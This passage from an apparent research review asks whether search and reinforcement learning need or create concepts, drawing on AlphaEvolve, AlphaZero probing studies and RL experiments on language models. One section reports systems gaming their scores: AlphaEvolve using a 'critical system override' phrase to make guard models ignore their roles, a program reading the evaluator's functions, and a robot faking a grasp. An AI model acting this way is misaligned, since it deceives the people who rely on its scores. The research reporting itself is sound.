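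If the feedback is the number of correct bits, a searcher can find a 20-bit string in at most 21 tries. It guesses any string, then flips each bit in turn, keeping the change if the score goes up and undoing it if the score goes down. For a 40-bit string, this method takes at most 41 tries, while a search with right-or-wrong feedback takes about 550 billion on average.

The shape of the score also matters in practice. Georgiev and colleagues searched for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring each arrangement by the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than scoring it by the number of touching cylinders.

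Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. The search stalled because its score didn't distinguish near misses from other failures. The mathematician suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. The AlphaEvolve team proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search explore while still favouring complete solutions.

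A score that rewards only complete success can match the goal exactly but give a search no way to tell which failed attempts came closer. Partial credit solves that problem, but the score then measures something slightly different from the goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu, et al., 2026) describes this tradeoff in the computer game NetHack, where the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers usually train them on the game's points, which players get for things like killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

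Whoever writes a score that gives partial credit must also know what partial success looks like. The system may then optimize for the goal without having the concept, but only because a person has already put part of the concept into the score.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that all search methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring a finite set of candidates.

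Suppose four candidates can each score 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible tables of scores. If a searcher has tried three candidates and all scored 1, two tables are still possible, one where the fourth scores 0 and one where it scores 1. The same is true after any other three results. So if all 16 tables are equally likely, earlier scores never help the searcher choose what to try next.

Flipping bits works on the secret string because two strings that differ in one bit have scores that differ by one. Most possible score tables have no such pattern, and averaged over all possible tables, flipping bits is no better than trying the strings in numerical order. The theorems therefore show that a search can beat blind guessing only if its method suits the scores. A searcher with excellent concepts would do no better on average, so the theorems are not an argument against searching without concepts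 in particular.

The theorems don't establish how often real goals have a pattern that a search can use. A typical table that gives each of the million strings a score from 0 to 20 would take about 4.6 million bits to write down. AlphaEvolve's evaluation functions for mathematical problems are usually very simple programs, so they are far from typical in this sense.

People often tailor the method to the problem. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared simple and elaborate search methods for finding better mathematical bounds. The methods performed about equally well in the same search space, and the choice of space mattered far more than the choice of method. A designer who picks a good space has already used some knowledge of what good answers look like.

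### Goals given by description

An agent told to make whatever the assay laboratory certifies as diamond needs concepts of the laboratory, samples and certificates, but not of carbon. People use words this way all the time. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Everything he knew about elms was equally true of beeches, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because he relied on other English speakers who can tell the two apart. Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labour*. If he ordered an elm for his garden and received a beech, he wouldn't have got what he wanted, even if he never noticed.

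In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how he can search for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: people don't need to search for what they already know, and can't search for what they don't know because they don't know what to look for.

Socrates replies that the soul learned everything before birth and only has to remember it. To demonstrate, he asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are 2 feet long. The boy first suggests sides of 4 feet, which gives an area of 16 square feet instead of 8, and then sides of 3 feet, which gives 9. After more questions from Socrates, he sees that the diagonal of the original square is the right length.

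One can accept the demonstration without believing in past lives. Aristotle replied that a person can know something in one way and not in another. The boy knew what "twice the area" meant and could check each suggestion, so he had a description of the answer and a test for it before he had the answer. This also explains how a searcher can recognize the answer, which was Meno's other question, provided that the searcher can apply the test. Someone who can't may rely on another person who can, as Putnam relies on a botanist to identify elms.

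The agent can likewise take stones to the laboratory. If the laboratory replies only "yes" or "no", the search could be as slow as the one for the secret string. A report such as "right density but too soft" would help the agent much more.

Saul Kripke, another philosopher, distinguished between using a description to give a word's meaning and using it only to fix what the word refers to. If "certified by the laboratory" is what the agent's goal means, a forged certificate is as good as a real one, just as pictures on its webcam would satisfy AIXI's goal if it were rewarded for pictures of diamonds. If the certificates only help to pick out a material, forging one achieves nothing, just as a beech that a botanist mislabels is still a beech on Putnam's account. Designers would presumably want their agent to understand "diamond" in the second way, but it would then have to work out what counts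 as the same material as the laboratory's samples, and carbon-14 would again be a hard case.

### When the score or the expert is wrong

Both methods rely on an outside score or authority to track the target. A small error rate may be harmless until somebody searches for the errors. Suppose the laboratory wrongly certifies one in every 10,000 kinds of fake diamond. A jeweller who unknowingly submits 100 different kinds of fake has about a 1% chance of getting a false certificate. An agent that tries a million kinds will find about 100 that pass, and it needs only one that is cheap to copy.

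Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do something similar with a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, another always lies, and the third tells the truth only when asked about the prize behind Door A. The player can ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve had to write a program to play the game, with cheap language models acting as the guards.

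AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the complicated questions confused the guards. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then began telling the guards to ignore their roles. Its final question announced a "critical system override" under which the guard had to tell the truth, and this earned the full $110 every time. By then, the score measured skill at manipulating weak language models instead of skill at logic puzzles.

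Human judges can be wrong in the same way. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

Sometimes the highest scores are the least trustworthy. In a cloud-computing task, *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) found that genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01, while cheating ones typically exceeded 0.015. While running, one program looked for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to pick the best option. The researchers discarded every score above 0.015, which would also remove any genuine solution that scored that high.

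A search can also go wrong without cheating. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of systems like AlphaEvolve (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*). For some programming-contest problems, they rescored each new best program on tests the search had never used. On one problem, one system's programs gained 1,606 rating points on these private tests, while another's lost 1,610 even though their public score had gone up.

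Mathematics is the most favourable case, because the score can be the goal itself. Anyone can check the new bounds on Erdős's problem by evaluating a formula. Even so, Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited approximate checks, such as one that tested only at certain points whether a function was positive. One mathematician in Bäuerle and colleagues' study had a program that redefined "length" for a list. AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics is therefore good evidence that search can work when the score is almost exactly right, but weaker evidence about goals that are hard to measure.

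One defence is to add another judge. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single cheating program with a very high score can become the parent of most later programs. In its system, a separate AI agent reads each program and keeps the cheating ones out of the pool of parents. But a strong enough search may find cheating programs that this agent also fails to catch.

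A system without the concept can't tell these failures from successes. The warehouse robot could raise the reading on its scale by pressing down with its arm, and if it has only the reading, it can't distinguish this from finding a heavy box. The researchers in these examples caught the failures because they understood the goal and looked at what the systems had done. If nobody has the concept, or nobody looks, the search will appear to be succeeding.

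### When the system acquires the concept

One can test whether a system has acquired a concept during its search by removing the score and checking whether it still tells good candidates from bad ones in new cases. A robot that keeps no record of the boxes it weighs will fail this test, however many it weighs. If it stores each reading along with the current its arm motor used, it can learn to judge a box's weight as soon as it lifts it. Similarly, someone who goes for enough walks with a botanist will learn to recognize elms without help, because their leaves are lopsided at the base. In both cases, the learner has to remember the feedback and be able to sense something that correlates with it.

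Systems like AlphaEvolve seem to retain surprisingly little from earlier in a search. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines of code added during a search were identical to lines the same search had deleted earlier. The database stores good programs, but apparently not the reasons other ideas failed.

Training a model on the problem it is trying to solve stores results in its weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used this kind of training to speed up a program for graphics chips, and timed the attempts only on Nvidia's H100. The best program was also faster than any human entry on three other chips, and on the A100 it took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human program. The search had evidently found something more general than a trick for the H100. This doesn't establish that the model had learned a general concept, because a program can work well on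 many chips even if its author doesn't know why.

The notes that Liu and colleagues' model writes come closer to explicit concepts. Each entry describes an idea, when it applies and how earlier programs used it, and the model chooses entries that might improve a new program before it sees that program's score. Using these notes beat training the weights on all five mathematical tasks, with about 83–85% less computation. *HarnessTTT* (2026) reports the opposite in a different setup, where training a model to direct a second, fixed model gave better results sooner than updating the prompt. It is therefore unclear whether what a search learns is better stored in weights or in words.

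Acquiring a concept of the target doesn't mean pursuing it. Natural selection eventually produced people, who understand reproductive success and often use contraception.

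## Does reward create concepts that were not there before?

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person. It started with the rules of each game and a neural network with random weights. It trained on no human games, and its only reward was the result of each game it played. Any concept of chess in its network must therefore have formed during training, whereas language models begin reinforcement learning with concepts taken from human text.

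AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a chess position, along with the seven before it, and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search uses p to decide which sequences of moves to explore and v to evaluate the positions they lead to. If the network gives a high probability to a move that loses the queen two moves later, the search will usually discover this, so it tends to choose better moves than the network would alone.

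The program plays against itself and stores the games. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

−Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + (result − v)²,

where π(a) is how strongly the search preferred move *a*. The first term pulls the network's preferences towards the search's, and the second pulls its predictions towards the actual results. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search produces better games to learn from.

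A player who loses the queen usually loses the game, so a network that detects threats to the queen predicts results more accurately. Training therefore favours weights that detect those threats, even though nobody tells the network that queens are valuable.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether AlphaZero's network had developed concepts that chess players would recognize. They defined a concept as a function c that gives each position a number. For example, c might be 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or it might score how freely the pieces can move. They took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote them by hand, and added 116 of their own.

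For each concept, the team trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts the concept from the network's internal activity. Each of the network's 20 main layers turns a position into 16,384 numbers, z, and the probe is a weighted sum of them, g(z) = wᵀz + b. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. The team fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. A weighted sum can't compute much about chess by itself, so if it predicts a concept well, the network has probably already computed most of that concept.

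For concepts that can take many values, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)²/Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, then r² = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. In a longer 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that probes could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position slightly better than this, using the tenth layer of a network that had trained for at least 64,000 steps.

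At the start of training, the probes did badly on most concepts at every layer. For many concepts, this changed at around step 32,000 of a million. From then on, accuracy rose quickly from layer to layer at the start of the network and levelled off after about the tenth layer.

The team also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate v. The number and value of the pieces mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached a similar conclusion from games between versions of AlphaZero, before seeing the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, the one from 32,000 valued them well, and later versions improved mainly in king safety.

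Separate training runs developed the concepts in much the same way, which the preprint calls a remarkable consistency, but they came to prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Of four runs, two gave one reply probabilities of 86% and 89%, and the other two gave the other reply probabilities of 89% and 93%. Reward seems to have produced the same concepts wherever they helped to win, and chance seems to have determined the choice of move where it made little difference.

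Probes recovered some human concepts poorly or not at all, and most of these concerned pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on weights may partly explain this, because information about pawns is spread over more of the board. They also looked for patterns in the network's activity without starting from human concepts, and could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

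Some human concepts fitted AlphaZero less well as it improved. The probes' accuracy on Stockfish's measure of threats rose during training and then fell. The most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation included 12 positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish follows an exchange of pieces to its end before scoring the position, so its scoring formula doesn't have to handle unfinished exchanges. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to look ahead.

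A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) give some evidence that AlphaZero uses the information it contains. They found directions in its internal activity that corresponded to known strategic themes, then pushed the activity along them. The network solved more puzzles on the matching theme, and it improved most with the directions that identified their theme most accurately.

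### In what sense the concepts are new

A network can't add information to its input. The input gives every piece's location, which determines whether White can take Black's queen. So even before training, the input passes the test for expressing this concept, or any other function of the position.

Training changes how easy the information is to use. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to understand. A weighted sum of piece locations can't determine whether a queen is under attack, because that depends on what stands between the pieces. In the trained network, a weighted sum of a fairly small number of activations can do so quite accurately. Reward moved the concept close to the span of the learned features, which can't happen in an agent whose features are fixed.

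*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) found an even more basic concept, adjacency, forming in a version of AlphaZero trained to play Hex on a 9 × 9 board. In this board game, players take turns filling six-sided cells, and whoever connects their own two edges of the board wins. The network received the board as a plain list of cells, with nothing to indicate which cells touch. Three-quarters of the way through training, the cells that the first layer represented most similarly were nearly always neighbours on the board.

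Lovering and colleagues also tested patterns that players teach to beginners. In a *bridge*, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. They built positions that a player would lose without using one of these patterns, and tested the program on them at different stages of training. The search started choosing the right moves before the network did, and generally before probes could find the patterns in the network's activity.

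The program therefore seems to have found the moves first by trying out sequences, and the network then learned to recognize the patterns by imitating the search. In this way, a system can learn a concept from search that didn't use it, and the concept then makes some of the searching unnecessary.

### Concepts that human experts lacked

Finding human concepts in AlphaZero doesn't establish whether it also has concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

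They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since whatever separated the two must have been learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with a line it rejected. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and zₜ⁻ its activity along the rejected one. The vector then represents something that the chosen line has more of. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

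This produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- *Teachability.* They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
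- *Novelty.* They fed the network positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and recorded the main directions in which its activity varied. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both. AlphaZero's games also showed more general evidence of something new. In one late layer, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, even though the human positions were at least as varied as raw input.

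Novelty in this sense depends on which positions occur in people's games. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to play it, or think it too risky against a human opponent.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles built from the surviving concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

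| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the group was small and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to rule this out, but few people play well enough to form one.

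It is also unclear how new the concepts were. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but Schut and colleagues say the combination surprised the grandmaster. By the standard used for the warehouse robot, this looks more like a new combination of old concepts than a new distinction.

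In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tried to put such ideas into words. They had language models explain why one move is better than another, and scored each explanation by how well its idea applied to new positions. When asked directly, the models mostly described surface features of the board. Press and Golubev's method has the models look for properties that appear after one move but not the other, which is similar to comparing chosen and rejected lines. This nearly tripled the average score, and the method also worked in Go, draughts and shogi. But it can only find ideas that a language model can express, so it would miss a concept that has no description in human terms.

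People can evidently learn from these systems without a method for extracting concepts. Dharna and colleagues cite research showing that human Go players improved after the success of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, by breaking away from traditional strategies.

### Distinctions that don't affect the result

AlphaZero's concepts are much weaker where they make no difference to winning. By the end of training, the Hex program could use all the patterns that help a player connect. Lovering and colleagues also tested *dead cells*, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them, and *captured cells*, which a player can make dead. A good player never wastes a turn on either, but the fully trained program did so in 25% of these tests.

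The reward explains why, because filling a dead cell when a player is certain to win may delay the win by a turn but doesn't change the reward. The program might recognize dead cells but not avoid filling them, or it might not recognize them. Its moves alone can't show which is true, but the probes also detected these patterns less reliably than the useful ones, which suggests that the network represents them less clearly. Similarly, Schut and colleagues point out in their preprint that nothing in AlphaZero's chess training rewards a quick win, and that it sometimes chooses a slow one.

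A system can also lack a concept that does matter, if situations that require it are rare in training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned through self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games without playing Go well. In Go, players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo build a large group that forms a closed loop around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save it. This strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

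The board contains all the information needed to see the danger. Such loops are presumably rare when a strong program plays itself, so a network could win nearly all its training games even if its way of judging safety fails on loops.

If Go programs misjudge loops because loops are rare in their training, more practice with loops should fix the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested training on hand-made positions containing loops, repeated training against newly discovered attacks, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the loop. The extra reward apparently taught the programs to handle the loops they had practised on without giving them a general concept of when a loop is in danger.

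*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that another chess network plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The pieces move as usual, so a fully general concept of a threat would still apply. This network learned by predicting good moves and evaluations rather than through self-play, so it is only indirect evidence about AlphaZero. But the paper notes that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard positions, so it is unclear how far AlphaZero's concepts would carry over to other positions.

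### What carries over to other systems

AlphaZero shows that a system doesn't need to start with the concepts its task requires. Training can produce a feature for a distinction if the reward depends on that distinction and it can be detected from the input. The warehouse robot could probably develop a feature for weight this way if it earned points only for heavy boxes and could sense its motor's current.

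A system with only a camera could not tell heavy boxes from light ones if they looked identical. Training changes how a network processes its input, but a better reward can't help it distinguish two states that produce the same readings on every sensor. A memory of earlier inputs sometimes can. This problem hardly arises in chess, because AlphaZero receives the whole board as input and every concept in these studies is a function of the position or of a sequence of positions.

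Having information isn't enough for reward to create a concept if no result depends on that information. Schut and colleagues note that human players take advantage of an opponent who is weak, tired or short of time. AlphaZero receives no information about an opponent's tiredness, but even a camera pointed at the opponent wouldn't have taught it the concept during training. It only played itself and neither side got tired, so tiredness never affected a result.

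Chess is also unusually well suited to learning concepts from reward. Training used about 4 billion positions (a million steps of 4,096 each), which the program could generate easily because it knew the rules exactly. The result of a finished game is also always clear. Somebody who wants a system to learn to tell whether a smile is sincere has no such simulator, and would probably have to use people's judgments as the reward. Training would then favour whatever distinctions affect those judgments, which could include sincerity but also the signs that convince people of it. This is the same ambiguity as in the case of the vault and its two reporters.

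AlphaZero's new concepts also did not give it new goals. Its network can represent king safety, but it has no input that would let a user tell it to keep its king safe even if that meant losing the game. Changing its goal would require a new reward and more training, or some other change to the program.

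## Does reinforcement learning give language models new concepts or select among old ones?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins, so it starts with some representation of most things people write about, such as queens, carbon and depression. Reinforcement learning might add new concepts, or it might only change how often the model uses the ones it has.

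Researchers usually study this with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks each answer and gives it 1 point if it is correct and 0 if not. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. Training then makes answer i more or less likely according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r))/std(r),

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. It can therefore learn only from questions that it already answers correctly now and then.

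Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning has more trouble finding new solutions in language than in board games. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, but a language model picks each token from tens of thousands, and a solution can run to thousands of tokens. A model with random weights would almost never find a correct one. Training on text first solves this problem, but it also makes nearly everything the model tries resemble what it has read. Attempts that depart from this are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so reinforcement learning pushes the model back towards what it already knew.

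Most experiments on this question test skills, such as solving a type of equation. A model can gain a new skill by using old concepts in a new order, so a new skill does not necessarily show that the model has learned a new concept.

### What a model can solve in many attempts

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training with a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they took n samples, counted the c correct ones and calculated

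pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

A model can get better at pass@1 and worse at pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one but stops it from ever solving the other:

| | Chance of solving A per attempt | Chance of solving B per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
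|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and tested it on new problems of the same kind:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
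| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The original model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics contest at least once. A version trained with reward solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also used the original model to calculate how likely it was to write the trained model's solutions, and the probabilities were high. They conclude that reward training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. *Distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the share of problems solved at least once, at every number of attempts tested.

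A high pass@k can overstate what a model knows, because even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts, and the answers to contest problems are short enough to guess. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest contest problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was properly reasoned.

The evidence that training narrows what a model can solve is less consistent. On an easier mathematics test, the original model solved 96.2% of problems within 256 attempts each, and versions trained with six algorithms all did slightly better, at 96.4% to 97.4%. However, a model that already solves most of a test within 256 attempts has little room to improve its score by learning a new method. The comparison of probabilities used only two problems.

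### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task with more room for improvement. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as one that removes adjacent repeated letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". They gave the functions meaningless names, so a model could not have read about them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately by imitating correct worked answers with the function's definition removed. The researchers then rewarded it for correctly applying two functions in a row, and tested it on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

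Reinforcement learning on chains of only two functions raised the model's share of correct answers from 5% to about 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left the model near zero on chains of three or more. So did *rejection fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates its own correct answers to the two-function problems, and which never got it above 2.6% on chains of three.

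The model's mistakes also changed. Before the second stage, it ignored the chain in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. After reward training on pairs, it always recognized the chain, and most of its remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

On short chains, the gap between the original and trained models shrank as they got more attempts, just as Yue and colleagues had found. For chains of five, the gap grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they used problems the original models could already solve.

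The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown scored about 17% on three-number problems, and 35% after reward training on strings alone. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, traced how such combinations form. They trained a model to simplify chains of symbols one step at a time, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single steps, then began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut and to reuse such shortcuts. Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid. In a second experiment, on simplifying logic circuits, the language model Qwen3-4B found short solutions in 16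 attempts after reward training that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It could apply the shortcuts to new variables and to a pattern that training had never required.

### When reward fails to teach a combination

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result using the numbers 0 to 10, with arithmetic that wraps round so that 10 + 10 = 9. They replaced the numbers with scrambled symbols so that the model could not rely on arithmetic it already knew. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several steps, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. The natural method is to work forwards on the first kind and backwards on the second.

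They taught copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B one method or both on problems of two to five steps, then rewarded correct answers to problems of six to nine steps:

| Methods taught | Find the result: before → after reward | Find the start: before → after reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

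The model that could use both methods had been choosing between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to match the method to the problem. Its accuracy in carrying out the methods improved more slowly, and only when it trained on problems harder than those it had started with. The models that started with only one method never developed the other.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained whole problems together, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. If the model had seen two-part chains before reward training, the training extended its skill to chains of three to five parts. A model that had seen no chains learned nothing about them from reward training, even though it could solve the parts. The researchers acknowledge that this result is in tension with the string experiment.

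The difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues rewarded chains of two parts, which their model could already solve given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started at three parts, and a model that had never seen a chain may have solved none of them, leaving it no successes to learn from.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, builds a general explanation on two measurements that researchers can take before reward training. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution. The other is how well it performs each component skill when somebody tells it which one to use, with the weakest component setting the score. Qu distinguishes three situations:

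- In *amplification*, complete solutions already appear, and reward makes them more frequent. Qu places Yue and colleagues' results here.
- In the *composition-limited* case, the model has every component but rarely or never puts them together.
- In the *acquisition-limited* case, at least one component is missing or unreliable.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned F alone or both operations, and some copies also saw examples of the two mixed together. All then received the same reward training on mixed sequences of two to four operations. The table gives pass@1 before and after it:

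| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

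Models that performed both operations perfectly could still learn nothing from reward. Gemma was the exception. According to its training records, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. Those rare successes were apparently enough for learning to start, though Gemma's results on the test problems had given no sign of them.

The experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, but is weaker evidence for the rest of the scheme. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring the components predicts more than the frequency of complete solutions does, and that toy operations are much easier to separate than the skills in real problems.

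Practising components separately also prepares a model poorly for combining them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, rewarded some models for single operations on lists, trees and other data structures, and others for sequences of operations. Training on sequences usually improved single operations too, but training on single operations did little for sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. They attribute this partly to accumulating errors. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 30 steps without a mistake only about 21% of the time. A model that has practised only single steps also has no experience of the intermediate states that a long sequence produces.

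### New strategies in mathematics

*OMEGA* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that combine two practised skills and on problems that demand greater novelty because they need a qualitatively different strategy. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on the separate skills above 69%. In almost all cases, though, models that had mastered both skills failed on problems that needed them together. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

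*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better results for combinations in programming. Its models wrote programs to simulate objects in boxes. After reward training on each feature separately, they passed every test on 60–70% of problems that combined two features, such as a rotating box and a moving box, up from almost none before training. The paper suggests that this is easier than combining mathematical skills because a programmer can join two pieces of a simulation without inventing a new line of reasoning. The models still scored near zero on problems with unusual motion, such as a path that repeats perfectly, where a solver has to discover a new *invariant* (a property that stays the same throughout).

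This is the closest these experiments come to testing for a new concept, because an invariant is often the idea that makes a mathematical problem solvable. Both tests date from 2025, and the programming test used a model with only 4 billion parameters, so they don't show what the strongest systems can do. Success on a harder problem would not settle the question by itself, because even a proof of a famous open problem might combine known ideas in an order nobody had tried. Mathematicians would have to read the proof to find out whether it contains a new idea.

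### What changes inside the model

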